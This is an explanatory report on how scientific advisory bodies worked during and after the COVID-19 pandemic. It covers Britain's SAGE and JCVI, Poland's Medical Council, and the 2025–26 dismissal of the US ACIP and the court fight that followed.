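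On 21 September, SAGE listed a circuit-breaker lockdown first among measures for immediate consideration, but Johnson chose weaker restrictions. The minutes were published on 12 October, hours after he had announced a new system of local tiers, and the leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, called for a circuit breaker the next day. Johnson did not change course until the end of the month, but publication meant he had to defend his decision against advice that everyone could read. Even so, the exception for live policy had kept that advice private for three weeks while infections rose.

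### Independent SAGE

David King, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2000 to 2007, responded to the secrecy around SAGE by setting up a rival group, Independent SAGE, and inviting about a dozen scientists and health experts. The group held its first meeting on 4 May 2020, the day the government released the names of SAGE's participants, and streamed the meeting live on YouTube. Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist at University College London, told the Inquiry that secrecy over SAGE's membership, minutes and reports was the main reason for founding Independent SAGE.

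The members of Independent SAGE were volunteers. Public donations helped pay for support staff, and The Citizens, a campaigning group co-founded by the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, helped to organise the work. No minister could dismiss the members or hold back a report. But they had no official access to unpublished government data and no channel to the prime minister, so they worked mostly from published data and addressed the public directly. Each week they presented the latest data online and took questions from journalists and viewers.

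The two groups overlapped. Michie and the psychologist Stephen Reicher sat on the independent group while advising the official SAGE through SPI-B. They could do both because SAGE's participants were outside academics who kept their freedom to speak.

Independent SAGE went further into policy than SAGE did. In May it opposed the government's plan to start reopening English primary schools on 1 June, and in July it called for a "zero Covid" strategy to eliminate the virus from Britain. Its defenders argued that open advice should work this way, with experts giving their reasons in public, answering questions and saying plainly what they would do. *Open science communication* (2022), a study of the group's first year by Martin McKee and other members, makes that case. They had good records of what the group had done, but they were judging their own work.

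Critics objected that the group mixed science with advocacy. Elimination is a political aim as well as an epidemiological one, since pursuing it means deciding how much schooling, income and freedom to give up. In Pielke's terms the members were issue advocates, but their name encouraged people to see them as arbiters. The name also confused viewers and some journalists, who could not always tell which SAGE had said what. "Independent" also implied that the scientists on the official body were not independent, although most of them were unpaid academics whom ministers had not chosen.

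Both sides had a point, partly because one was talking about the group's openness and the other about its advocacy. The openness addressed a real failure. The official SAGE adopted much of it within a month, though Vallance was already pressing for the change and nobody can say how much the rival group hastened it. The group could have been open without campaigning for zero Covid. If it had published its reading of the data alongside several strategies and their drawbacks, it would have been harder to accuse of advocacy, but it would probably also have attracted less attention.

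### "Following the science"

Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett objected that the phrase made scientific advice sound like the only influence on decisions and hid the disagreements among scientists. Vallance thought ministers had probably meant to show that they were listening, but he also told the Inquiry that they had at times wanted to hide behind the science.

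Johnson said he had recognised by 28 February that the hardest choices were moral and political and belonged to elected politicians, but his government kept using the phrase. The televised briefings reinforced it, because Vallance and Whitty stood next to ministers and nobody was there to explain the economic advice.

If Cairney is right, the phrase described March 2020 fairly accurately, but it described the rest of the year poorly. On 4 July the government lifted most restrictions in England despite advice that this was high-risk. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* quotes the Inquiry as saying that the Eat Out to Help Out scheme, which subsidised restaurant meals that August, was "devised in the absence of any scientific advice". In September ministers decided against the circuit breaker. They were entitled to make all of these decisions and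 had economic and social reasons for them, but throughout the spring they had led the public to believe that scientists were in charge.

Scientists took much of the blame. When the government announced a second lockdown at the end of October, it partly justified the decision with draft worst-case scenarios from the modelling group. Like most worst cases, these did not happen, and newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for failed predictions, although the scenarios had never been predictions. Two men accosted and assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Van-Tam's family received threats that their throats would be cut. Devi Sridhar, who sat on the Scottish group, said she did not know whether she would serve on such a body again.

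Whitty thought governments should publish scientific advice by default, but he worried that if they also published names, frightened experts might refuse to advise at all. Yet without names, nobody can check the participants' expertise or conflicts of interest. Hallett responded mainly by recommending better protection for advisers, including help with personal and online security.

### The recommendations and the government's reply

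Four of Hallett's nineteen recommendations deal with the expert groups. She wanted representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland at SAGE from the start of an emergency, a register of experts that the government refreshes through open calls, and routine publication of scientific, economic and social advice. She also wanted standard terms for advisers, with pay when the work takes them away from their jobs. Elsewhere in the report she asked governments to tell the groups how the advice had been used. This is weaker than a duty to reply, because officials could do it in private, and she did not make it a formal recommendation.

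The UK Government (2026) replied on 25 March 2026 that it broadly agreed. It had already changed its guidance so that chief scientific advisers from the three devolved governments can observe SAGE from the outset. Officials would improve the existing register of experts during 2026, but open calls were only a longer-term ambition because they might attract more applications than staff could assess. By 2027, the Government Office for Science would review the terms for advisers and write guidance on when to compensate the universities and companies that employ them.

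The government's reply was more guarded about publication. It said the Government Office for Science would "endeavour" to release SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable, but made no specific promise to publish economic advice. It also left future ministers free to withhold technical advice after weighing the nature of the emergency, the maturity of the advice and "public opinion". The BSE Inquiry had warned against letting public opinion determine what the public is told.

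## Poland's Medical Council and other advisory boards created during the pandemic

Until November 2020, Poland's prime minister had no board of outside scientists to advise him on COVID-19. Ministers often mentioned consulting experts but did not name them during the first wave. The health ministry published a list of its consultants on 20 May and later set up two teams made up mostly of officials, as Koppl, Pronin and colleagues recount in *Bespoke scapegoats* (2023).

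In November, during a severe second wave, Poland's prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, created the Medical Council. Its job was to analyse the pandemic, propose measures and give opinions on legislation, according to Notes from Poland's *Three quarters of Poland's Covid council resign in protest at government inaction* (2022). It had 15 members, later 17, all doctors or specialists in disease. The chairman, Andrzej Horban, was also Morawiecki's chief adviser on COVID-19.

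In a letter to the Senate, the Polish Ministry of Health (2021) called the council an auxiliary body of the prime minister and said the government consulted it on key decisions. Koppl, Pronin and colleagues note in *Bespoke science* (2025) that Prime Minister Morawiecki could appoint and dismiss its members as he liked, and that nobody recorded its meetings. The main evidence of what the council advised is therefore its published recommendations, which were few at first.

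### Advice on vaccines and restrictions

The council issued two formal recommendations in November 2020 and no more until February 2021. In between, the government launched its vaccination programme. It named the council as one of four bodies responsible for deciding who should get the vaccine first, but how much the council contributed is uncertain. On 5 March 2021 the council recommended longer intervals between doses, a day after the head of the prime minister's office had announced them. Koppl and colleagues take this as a sign that the council was formalising what the government had already decided. But the council could have given the advice in a meeting before writing it down, and without minutes outsiders cannot tell.

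But Robert Flisiak, one of the members who later resigned, said cooperation with the government had been excellent until the middle of 2021, according to Holt's *Polish Government COVID-19 advisors resign* (2022), a news report in the *Lancet*. By then fewer people were coming forward for vaccination, and opposition to vaccines was growing.

That August the health minister, Adam Niedzielski, publicly questioned how much of the case for a third dose was about public health and how much was about drug companies wanting to sell more. The remark offended doctors, but the government later came to support third doses. The council formally recommended boosters in mid-September, and Morawiecki and Niedzielski attended its meeting on boosters in October. Afterwards the Polish government's *Third dose of COVID-19 vaccine for adults as the main topic* (2021) announced that third doses for all adults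 could begin within a few weeks.

The council had less success with restrictions. On 22 November 2021 it recommended restrictions in counties with more than 9 hospitalisations per 100,000 people, according to Radio Kraków's *Rada Medyczna zaleca ograniczenia w powiatach*. It also wanted the authorities to enforce the existing rules, including by denying entry and service to people who knowingly broke them. Later that month Niedzielski said restrictions were not a very effective way to limit the pandemic. The government then limited the number of people in restaurants, shops and cultural venues, but many experts thought the limits were too weak and too easy to evade.

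According to Flisiak, the government also rejected the council's proposals for a COVID pass and for a law letting employers check their workers' COVID status. This was partly because it lacked the votes. Notes from Poland reported that ministers were struggling to persuade MPs in their own camp to back a law on workplace checks. In such a case, experts may convince the prime minister and still see their proposal fail because his party opposes it.

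### The resignations of January 2022

In early January 2022 Barbara Nowak, a regional school superintendent and supporter of the ruling Law and Justice party, called vaccination against COVID-19 an "experiment". The council and the health minister wanted her dismissed. The education minister condemned the remark but kept her in her post.

On 14 January, 13 of the council's 17 members resigned, according to Euronews (2022), the *Lancet* and Polish broadcasters. Horban stayed. The 13 said in their statement that their recommendations had no effect on what the government did, and that ministers and officials had increasingly tolerated people who denied the danger of the virus and the value of vaccines. They also criticised the "very limited efforts" against the autumn wave and the Omicron variant, given how many deaths everyone expected. The members were being criticised for policies they had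 argued against, and Radio Lublin's *Premier Morawiecki powołał Radę ds. walki z COVID-19* (2022) quotes their complaint that people had repeatedly accused the council of having too little influence on the government.

Morawiecki's office replied that it also had to consider the views of businesspeople, educators and others, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Most of Poland’s pandemic advisers resign over govt backing*. This was a reasonable point, since infectious disease specialists cannot say what closing restaurants would cost, but the reply did not address any particular recommendation. A duty to reply would have required the government to explain, for example, its objections to a COVID pass.

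A week later Morawiecki abolished the council and appointed a COVID-19 Council of 29 people. The Polish government's *Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki establishes COVID-19 Council* (2022) described the members as experts in medicine and the socio-economic sciences. The new council's tasks included analysing social and economic conditions, and Morawiecki kept the power to appoint and dismiss its members. Anna Piekarska, who had resigned from the old council, told Holt that the government would ignore the new one too if it gave the same advice, and that nothing would change if it said what the government wanted to hear. By July 2022 the government was citing high immunity and planning no further restrictions, so there was less to disagree about and her prediction was never really tested.

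### Why governments created new boards

Before the pandemic, Poland already had a national institute of public health and a government crisis team dating from 2007. Other governments had similar institutions, yet most still created new boards for COVID-19. Roger Koppl of Syracuse University and his co-authors, Kira Pronin, Nick Cowen, Marta Podemska-Mikluch and Pablo Paniagua, think the reasons were largely political. They work in public choice, a school of economics that assumes politicians and scientists have the same motives as everyone else, including self-interest.

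Their 2023 paper starts from the political scientist Kent Weaver's observation that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians would rather avoid blame than claim credit. In ordinary times a national government can leave risky decisions to local authorities and let them take the blame. In a long national crisis people expect the government itself to act, and it may look for experts to blame instead. Established experts are poorly suited to this because delegating decisions to them limits ministers' freedom to change course, and they may "bite back" by publicly blaming the ministers.

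Koppl and colleagues argue that a new board is more convenient for a government for four reasons. It is small and official, so voters know whom to blame. Ministers can create and abolish it at will, which gives members a reason to be docile. Ministers also choose the members, and if they pick people who already agree, the advice will look unanimous. Since the members are real experts, the government can present them as an outside authority that it would be irresponsible to disobey.

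A narrow membership reduces the chance of criticism from inside the board but leaves a larger number of qualified people outside it with reason to object, a weakness the paper takes from the political scientist Christopher Hood. Britain's Independent SAGE consisted largely of such people.

The 2025 version puts less weight on blame and more on control. It predicts that in an uncertain crisis governments will create a board if they want scientific backing and the freedom to change course, and expect to be able to control the advice. They keep control by choosing a narrow range of members or, if they have to include a wide range, by giving the board a narrow mandate.

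Koppl and colleagues compare Italy, Britain, the United States, Poland, Uganda and Sweden. Italy fits their argument well. Its main committee consisted of health specialists and officials, and its mandate did not restrict the topics it could address. A more varied committee on economic and social questions had to coordinate with the medical one and mostly planned the recovery after lockdown. In the United States, about 67 per cent of the members of President Trump's task force were identifiably Republican and none were identifiably Democrat. On President Biden's response team, 56 per cent were identifiably Democrat and none were identifiably Republican. But the members of both were government employees, so the change of party is weak evidence of how governments treat independent experts.

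Koppl and colleagues think the Polish government avoided setting up an advisory board in the spring of 2020 because of the presidential election due on 10 May. A constitutional state of emergency would have delayed the vote until at least 90 days after the emergency ended, and the ruling party's candidate was ahead. Doctors on an official board would probably have advised a postponement. By November the election was over and large crowds were protesting against a court ruling on abortion, so restrictions on gatherings suited the government politically as well as medically.

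### Sweden's standing agency

Sweden is the only one of the six countries that did not create a board. Its Public Health Agency led the response, with state epidemiologist Anders Tegnell as its public face, and the country had no lockdown. Other researchers attribute this to high public trust and to the constitution, which bars ministers from interfering in agencies' work.

Koppl and colleagues put more weight on the January Agreement of 2019. To get into office, the prime minister, Stefan Löfven, had promised two smaller parties a 73-point programme that included better conditions for business. Koppl and colleagues argue that a lockdown would have broken this promise and brought down his fragile coalition, so he had no freedom of action and no use for a board that would help him protect it.

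The coalition was fragile, and it fell in 2021 when it tried to carry out the agreement's rent reform. But that January it had survived passing a temporary COVID-19 law that provided for further restrictions and ways to enforce them. The claim that a lockdown in 2020 would have brought the government down is a guess.

If the constitution kept Swedish ministers from taking over the advice, other countries designing an expert body could copy its legal protection. If the January Agreement was decisive, the ministers' restraint was an accident of coalition politics. The Swedish case cannot show which explanation is right, because both conditions were present at once. The 2023 paper also remarks that Tegnell would have been a convenient scapegoat if the Swedish strategy had failed, which suggests that a government can blame an existing expert without creating a new board.

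### Blame avoidance or a need for expertise

A need for expertise would also explain many of the same facts. The virus was new, and a health agency staffed for ordinary years may have too few modellers and virologists. A prime minister can recruit them quickly by inviting professors onto a board.

To tell the two motives apart, it would help to know what the existing agency could not do and whether the new board could do it. If the board duplicated the skills of an agency whose advice ministers disliked, that would suggest the ministers wanted control. Appointment records would be better evidence, especially if they showed ministers rejecting well-qualified candidates for their opinions. Polls could show whether voters blamed the experts. Koppl and colleagues worked mainly from government documents, news reports and published case studies, which seldom contain such evidence. They concede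 that their method, looking for what differing countries with the same outcome have in common, is weak at identifying causes.

The timing in Poland gives them some support. Scientists knew least about the virus in the spring of 2020, so a government that mainly wanted expertise had the most reason to appoint a board then. But nobody has produced a document showing that ministers held back for fear of what doctors would say about the election. Another, innocent explanation for the delay until November is that deaths in Poland early that month were running at more than twice their normal level, the worst excess in the European Union.

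The Medical Council was not very successful as a scapegoat. The 2023 paper rates the risk that a new board will turn against the government as low, because ministers choose compliant members and can replace the board if they misjudge. Morawiecki did replace the Council, but only after its members had made their accusations and foreign newspapers had reported them.

The prediction about narrow membership is difficult to refute because "narrow" can mean either few disciplines or shared politics. Poland's second council had a broad mandate and 29 members from many fields, a combination that governments are predicted to avoid. Koppl and colleagues still count it as narrow because they say its members were aligned with the ruling party, but they give little evidence of this. They say the first council was aligned with the party too, although three quarters of its members had just quit in protest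 at the government. They also classify South Korea's crisis headquarters as a new board because the president can control its membership, even though a standing law provides for it.

Germany's experience shows that permanent advisory bodies are not always harder for governments to control than new ones. *The Role of Scientific Expertise in COVID-19 Policy-making* (Hodges et al., 2022) found that the Robert Koch Institute, the permanent public health agency, had a major impact but limited autonomy from the government. A new government then set up an advisory body with more autonomy. The terms on which a body works seem to affect its independence at least as much as its age does.

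The 2023 paper recommends that governments rely on existing institutions and face formal obstacles to creating new boards. If they do create one, it recommends that the legislature vet the members. It argues that a government that picks the experts alone can use them to make decisions it has already taken look scientific and unavoidable, whereas a parliament would insist on a wider range of interests. The 2025 version ends without this proposal. Vetting would restrain a prime minister only if the opposition had some say in it, since a loyal majority could approve any list he sent. It might also give parties a reason to treat scientists as their nominees.

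### Counting the members

The quality of a board's advice is hard to judge. Pielke, in *Improve how science advice is provided to governments* (2023), reports that more than a hundred researchers in almost 20 countries had been evaluating official advice during the pandemic. They found that the advice had performed unevenly and that people disagreed about what "science advice" is supposed to be.

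In April 2020 Rajan, Koch and colleagues surveyed the Covid-19 task forces of 24 countries for *Governance of the Covid-19 response* (2020). They searched government websites, news articles and official documents, and at least two of them independently classified each member by current job or speciality. Politicians, virologists and epidemiologists predominated. Spain's committee consisted of three infectious disease specialists and three epidemiologists. Hardly any country included community groups or experts on mental health, child development or domestic violence, although lockdowns affected all three. Some of the broader committees were in poorer countries. Guinea's included an economist, a psychologist and two social anthropologists, and Chad's included a lawyer and a historian.

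The survey supports Koppl and colleagues' claim that the boards' expertise was narrowly medical, but it cannot show why. It did not examine any advice, so it also cannot show whether narrow boards gave worse advice. It mixes expert groups with committees of ministers and officials, who made the decisions themselves. For Britain, it lists three specialist committees but not SAGE, whose membership was still secret. Rajan and colleagues acknowledged that their information might be incomplete or out of date, and that a board's membership does not show everyone a government consults.

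In *Symptoms of a broken system* (2020), van Daalen, Bajnoczki and colleagues examined the gender balance of pandemic decision-making and expert bodies. They searched for these bodies in all 193 United Nations member states, using volunteers, published documents and enquiries to governments and World Health Organization offices. By June 2020 they had full membership details for 115 bodies in 87 countries. Men were the majority on 85.2 per cent of these bodies and women on 11.4 per cent, and four bodies (3.5 per cent) had equal numbers. Expert groups tended to have more women than decision-making committees.

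The imbalance is so large that a few mistakes would not change the overall result, but the figures for single bodies are less reliable. For Britain's vaccine committee, van Daalen and colleagues counted 4 women among 20 members, while the survey by Rajan and colleagues a few weeks earlier had found 9 among 21. Van Daalen and colleagues include Poland among 55 countries where they could not identify any task force, which agrees with Koppl and colleagues' account of that spring. They also include Germany, although Rajan and colleagues had already listed a German crisis unit.

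Van Daalen and colleagues argue that more women in leadership would bring in new viewpoints, disrupt groupthink and improve risk management. Their count does not test this, because they did not compare the advice or results of boards with more and fewer women. They cite an early study that found far fewer deaths in countries led by women, but it looked at heads of government, not advisory boards, and they suggest that societies that elect women may differ in other ways.

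### Interviews with advisers

For *Following the science* (2021), Colman, Wanat and colleagues interviewed 21 official scientific advisers in Belgium, the Netherlands, Britain, Sweden and Germany between December 2020 and April 2021. They had invited 84 people. Of those interviewed, 16 were biomedical scientists and 5 were social scientists.

Many described the early advice as one-dimensional. One British adviser reported having to learn how to present surveys and interviews as legitimate evidence, while colleagues readily accepted medical findings. The advice could therefore remain narrow even after missing disciplines gained a seat. *There Is No One Truth*, a 2026 study of six German committees, likewise found that certain disciplines dominated discussion and that it was usually unclear what kind of evidence members were relying on.

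Some of Colman and colleagues' interviewees thought politicians were using them to justify unpopular decisions. A Dutch adviser objected to the prime minister's remark that he did what the advisory board said, because it made the scientists appear responsible for policy. The scapegoat theory predicts this behaviour, but these accounts do not show that anyone created a board to take the blame. The same adviser also said the board had thought there was very little evidence for wearing masks in the street, but had drawn up its advice under social pressure.

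When governments ignored their advice, most of these advisers accepted that elected politicians should decide, and many avoided criticising decisions in public. They wanted to keep a good relationship with ministers and feared undermining trust in the measures. Some said politicians had asked them not to comment. Others went to the media when they thought the official channel was failing, usually speaking for themselves rather than their board.

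The interviews are good evidence of how advice can go wrong, but weak evidence of how often it did. Colman and colleagues recruited participants through the network of a European research project and by personal referral. Only one participant worked in Germany and two in Sweden. Three people withdrew for fear of being identified, so the most exposed advisers may be missing. The researchers interviewed no ministers, so any complaint that a government ignored good advice comes only from the people who gave it.

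## Vaccine committees whose advice has legal force

Two vaccine committees can sometimes make a government act, unlike the advisers Colman and colleagues interviewed, who could complain when a government ignored them but could not compel it. Certain recommendations of Britain's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) oblige the health secretary to provide a vaccine in England, and those of the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) help determine which vaccines insurers must pay for. Neither committee is a regulator, since other bodies license vaccines and neither committee can punish anyone for disregarding its advice.

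### Britain's duty to implement

Until 2009, ministers were free to accept or reject JCVI's advice. Regulations that took effect on 1 April that year require the health secretary to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that certain JCVI recommendations are carried out in England. The aim was to give people a right to recommended vaccines that they could enforce in court, similar to their right to drugs recommended by NICE, the body that judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service.

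Under the regulation headed *Obligation on the Secretary of State to ensure implementation of JCVI recommendations*, the health secretary is obliged to implement a recommendation only if the secretary referred the question to the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) and the full committee, not a subcommittee, answered it. The recommendation must also concern a new national vaccination programme or a change to an existing one, and rest on an assessment that demonstrates cost-effectiveness. Recommendations on vaccines for travel or for particular jobs are excluded. In *The United Kingdom Joint Committee on Vaccination* (2010), Andrew Hall, then the committee's chair, described all decisions that do not meet these conditions as "merely advisory".

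JCVI's terms of reference, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published, still let it advise without being asked on any vaccination matter it considers appropriate. But unrequested advice does not trigger the duty, so a health secretary who does not want to pay for a vaccine can avoid the duty by not asking JCVI about it.

The cost test prevents JCVI from committing the health service to buy a vaccine regardless of price. In June 2013 the health secretary asked the committee for a recommendation on a new vaccine against meningitis B. That July, it took the initial view that routine use in infants was very unlikely to be cost-effective at any price. Doctors, charities and the manufacturer objected, and JCVI revised its analysis. In March 2014 it recommended the vaccine for infants if the government could buy it at a price that met a benchmark of about £20,000 for each extra year of healthy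 life. This in effect set a maximum price for the negotiation between ministers and the manufacturer, in which JCVI took no part. The two sides took another year to agree a price, and the programme began in September 2015.

The duty comes from regulations signed by a health minister, and a later minister could replace them without a new act of parliament.

### The vaccine for 12 to 15 year olds

In the summer of 2021 British ministers had to decide whether to offer Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine to all children aged 12 to 15. The US committee, ACIP, had recommended it for that age group in May. The British committee, JCVI, had advised it only for children who were at particular risk or lived with someone who was. On 3 September JCVI declined to recommend the vaccine for everyone in the age group.

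The committee estimated that a million first doses would keep about 87 healthy children out of hospital and 2 out of intensive care. The same doses might cause between 3 and 17 cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that was usually mild but whose long-term effects nobody yet knew. JCVI concluded that the benefits were slightly greater than the known harms, but not by enough to justify vaccinating everyone. It said the effects on schooling were outside its remit and suggested that ministers consult the chief medical officers of the four UK nations about them.

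The four officers accepted JCVI's clinical assessment and consulted the medical royal colleges and public health specialists. They then also considered the harm to children from missing school, but not any benefit to adults. On 13 September they recommended a single dose. The governments agreed, and vaccination in English schools began the following week.

The 2009 duty had no bearing on this because it can compel a minister to provide a vaccine that JCVI recommends, but does not stop a minister from offering one that JCVI has declined to recommend. A government that wants to do more than the committee advises is therefore free to look for support elsewhere.

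JCVI itself had proposed the referral to the chief medical officers, and both groups published their reasoning, so anyone could see that they agreed about the medicine and that lost schooling had tipped the balance. This weakens the objection that ministers got the answer they wanted by asking someone else, although the chief medical officers were senior officials, not an independent body. JCVI could have weighed the schooling too if its mandate had allowed it, but its members were mostly specialists in vaccines and infection, with no special skill in judging how missed lessons affect children.

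### What an ACIP vote sets in motion

ACIP dates from 1964 and advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Its working groups review the evidence, and the committee then discusses it in public, votes, and sends its recommendations to the CDC's director. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) lists benefits, harms, cost, fairness and feasibility among the factors members consider.

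The federal judge Brian Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, described the legal consequences of an ACIP vote. The Affordable Care Act requires insurers to cover vaccines that "have in effect a recommendation" from ACIP, free to the patient, and a regulation treats a recommendation as in effect once the CDC's director has adopted it. Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and the health system for veterans also tie benefits to the committee's work. Congress told the health secretary to use a list that ACIP itself establishes for Vaccines for Children, a programme that buys vaccines for about half of American children.

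The CDC's schedule also affects who can be sued, because a federal compensation scheme that shields doctors and manufacturers covers only types of vaccine that the agency recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women. Many states' rules on school entry, insurance and which vaccines pharmacists may give refer to ACIP or the schedule. The government argued in court that states were free to ignore a set of recommendations. Murphy thought this unrealistic, since some states risked losing federal money if they did so.

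The health secretary appoints the committee's members. Before 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul* (2026), secretaries usually filled seats in rotation, choosing from people whom scientific and medical organisations had nominated and CDC and department officials had vetted. Candidates supplied references and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee checked whether the membership covered enough specialities. The process took about two years.

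The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets minimum legal requirements for ACIP and other committees that advise the executive branch. Each committee must have a written charter, announce its meetings in advance, normally open them to the public, and provide access to its papers. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do, and there must be safeguards against improper influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members. The Act does not protect members from dismissal.

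### The dismissals of June 2025

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. Before the confirmation, Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose vote had been in doubt, told the Senate that Kennedy had promised to keep ACIP's recommendations unchanged. On 27 May, without consulting the committee, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. He dismissed all 17 members on 9 June and named the first replacements two days later.

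Kennedy gave conflicts of interest as his reason, writing in the *Wall Street Journal* that they had plagued the committee for years and that it had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines. Earlier investigations gave the charge of conflicts some support. In 2000 a congressional investigation found that four of the eight members who had voted for guidelines on a rotavirus vaccine had ties to companies developing rival versions. In 2009 the health department's inspector general examined outside advisers to the CDC and reported that the agency had accepted incomplete disclosure forms from 97 per cent of them, and had missed or failed to resolve potential conflicts for 64 per cent.

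Kennedy had earlier cited the 97 per cent as the share of advisers with conflicts, but it measured faulty paperwork, across 17 CDC committees in 2007. In a study published in *JAMA* in August 2025, Genevieve Kanter of the University of Southern California and colleagues counted the conflicts that ACIP members had declared since 2000. The share of members reporting one fell from about 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024, and research funding was the most common kind. The study covered only declared conflicts, and the inspector general had shown that declarations can be incomplete. Even so, a problem on that scale would call for better checks and the removal of particular members, but Kennedy removed everyone, including those with nothing to declare.

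In its announcement, the department also justified the dismissals by saying that the previous administration had appointed all 17 members and that the Trump administration could not otherwise have chosen a majority until 2028.

The new committee voted in June 2025 against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. In September it moved COVID-19 vaccines from routine use to "shared clinical decision-making", in which doctor and patient decide case by case. In December it voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative. None of the three changes ended insurance cover for the remaining vaccines, but doctors no longer had a federal recommendation to give those shots by default.

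The CDC's director still had to approve each vote. Trump dismissed Susan Monarez as director that August, less than a month after she took office. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she approve ACIP's recommendations in advance, which Kennedy denied. Her acting successor, Jim O'Neill, revised the childhood schedule on 5 January 2026, cutting the vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11. He acted on the advice of three other agency heads rather than ACIP, although Kennedy had by then chosen all its members.

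### The court order and the empty committee

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical organisations had sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and every vote the new committee had taken. These rulings were preliminary, based on what the plaintiffs are likely to prove. One part of the test was whether the harm to them was irreparable, and he called that a close call. He granted no relief against the May 2025 order on COVID-19 vaccines, because later decisions might already have superseded it.

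The judge held that the CDC could not change the vaccine schedule without at least considering ACIP's recommendations, because Congress had mentioned the committee in several statutes and those mentions would be pointless if the director could act alone. The government's lawyer argued that courts could not review the schedule at all, and maintained this when the judge asked about a hypothetical federal policy of sponsoring lunches where people could catch measles.

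Murphy reviewed the appointed members one by one and found that at most 6 of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines, including two, appointed weeks earlier, whom he assumed to be qualified. The others included a transplant surgeon, a psychiatrist and an emergency doctor. Many were accomplished, he wrote, but ACIP is not "just a committee of doctors". He relied heavily on the short biographies on the committee's website because the government had offered little else, and he accepted that fuller evidence might change the picture. The hurried selection, which had taken less than four months even on a generous reading, also counted against the government.

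Murphy's decision is easier to defend where it compares the appointments with the department's own documents than where it assesses an epidemiologist's publications. The committee's charter and its membership balance plan both called for expertise in vaccines or immunisation, and officials gave no reason for departing from them. This argument depends on written criteria, which the secretary controlled. In April the department issued a new charter that widened the kinds of expert who could serve, according to HealthDay's *HHS Updates Vaccine Panel Requirements After Judge's Decision* (2026). Another charter, in June, narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more weight on other ways to prevent disease.

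The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. At the appeal hearing on 6 October, the chief judge said that Murphy's order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). By then, the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings.

Murphy had refused to ban ACIP from meeting or to stop Kennedy from appointing a lawful committee, although accounts of this stalemate often say that the court has stopped ACIP from meeting. The government said it could not risk new appointments because the court might block them too. In November 2026 ACIP still had a charter but hardly any members, and the department was accepting nominations until the end of the year.

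A law that makes payment depend on a committee's vote works badly when the committee cannot vote, and the paralysis hurts people on both sides of the argument. In April, Reuters' *COVID Shots, Newer Vaccines in Limbo After Court Dinged Kennedy’s Advisory Panel* (2026) warned that Americans could enter the next respiratory season without clear guidance on COVID-19 and updated flu vaccines. By late September, decisions on vaccine recommendations had stopped altogether, according to Stobbe's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (2026). Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a conference that nobody was deciding whether to recommend an extra early measles dose during the current outbreak, or what Vaccines for Children should cover.

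### Legal force and the power to appoint

A minister who dislikes the advice of a purely advisory committee can ignore it and take the criticism. When the law attaches money and liability to a committee's recommendations, ignoring them may not be enough, and the surest way to change the outcome is to change who votes. The more legal force the advice has, the more valuable control over appointments becomes, and the more protection members need against dismissal. ACIP's recommendations had a great deal of legal force, but its members had almost no protection. Only custom had kept secretaries from replacing the whole committee, until one who did not feel bound by it did so.

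The American case is consistent with this account but does not prove it. Morawiecki replaced Poland's Medical Council although its advice bound nobody, so legal force is not the only reason to want different experts. JCVI's recommendations have had legal force since 2009, and no health secretary has dismissed its members en masse. British ministers may have had less reason to, since they agree with the committee about most vaccines, they decide which questions it can give binding answers to, and the cost test protects their budget. Kennedy also tried to bypass ACIP, in May 2025 and January 2026. But the January attempt failed in court because Congress had given the committee a role in law, so there was still reason to fight over its membership.

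Stronger protection is hard to arrange in the United States. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* on the Preventive Services Task Force, another expert panel whose recommendations oblige insurers to pay. The Court upheld the panel's powers because the health secretary can dismiss its members at will and block its recommendations before they take effect. If Congress gave such experts both binding powers and secure terms, they might count as senior officers, whom the president must nominate and the Senate confirm.

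According to the *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), Murphy asked whether *Braidwood* had taken ACIP outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and so outside the balance rule on which the plaintiffs relied. The plaintiffs replied that ACIP was still "a primarily advisory body", because its recommendations lead to insurance cover only when the CDC's director adopts them. ACIP's defenders therefore had to rely on the director's approval, which kept the committee within the act but also gives a hostile administration a second opportunity to block the experts' advice.

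A third way for a secretary to get round them is to use a different committee. In August 2026 Kennedy was seeking members for the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which had last met in 2024 (Roll Call, *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee*, 2026). This would give him expert backing without the same legal effect, since ACIP's role in the insurance statutes does not pass to another panel merely because a secretary prefers that panel's advice.

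### Rival advice from doctors and states

Medical societies acted before the courts ruled. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule in August 2025, and Kennedy warned doctors the same day that recommendations outside the CDC's list had no protection under the federal compensation scheme. The academy still issued a 2026 schedule, which recommends routine vaccination against 18 diseases, according to YubaNet (2026). The Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota reviews evidence for the societies and publishes its search methods so that others can check its conclusions.

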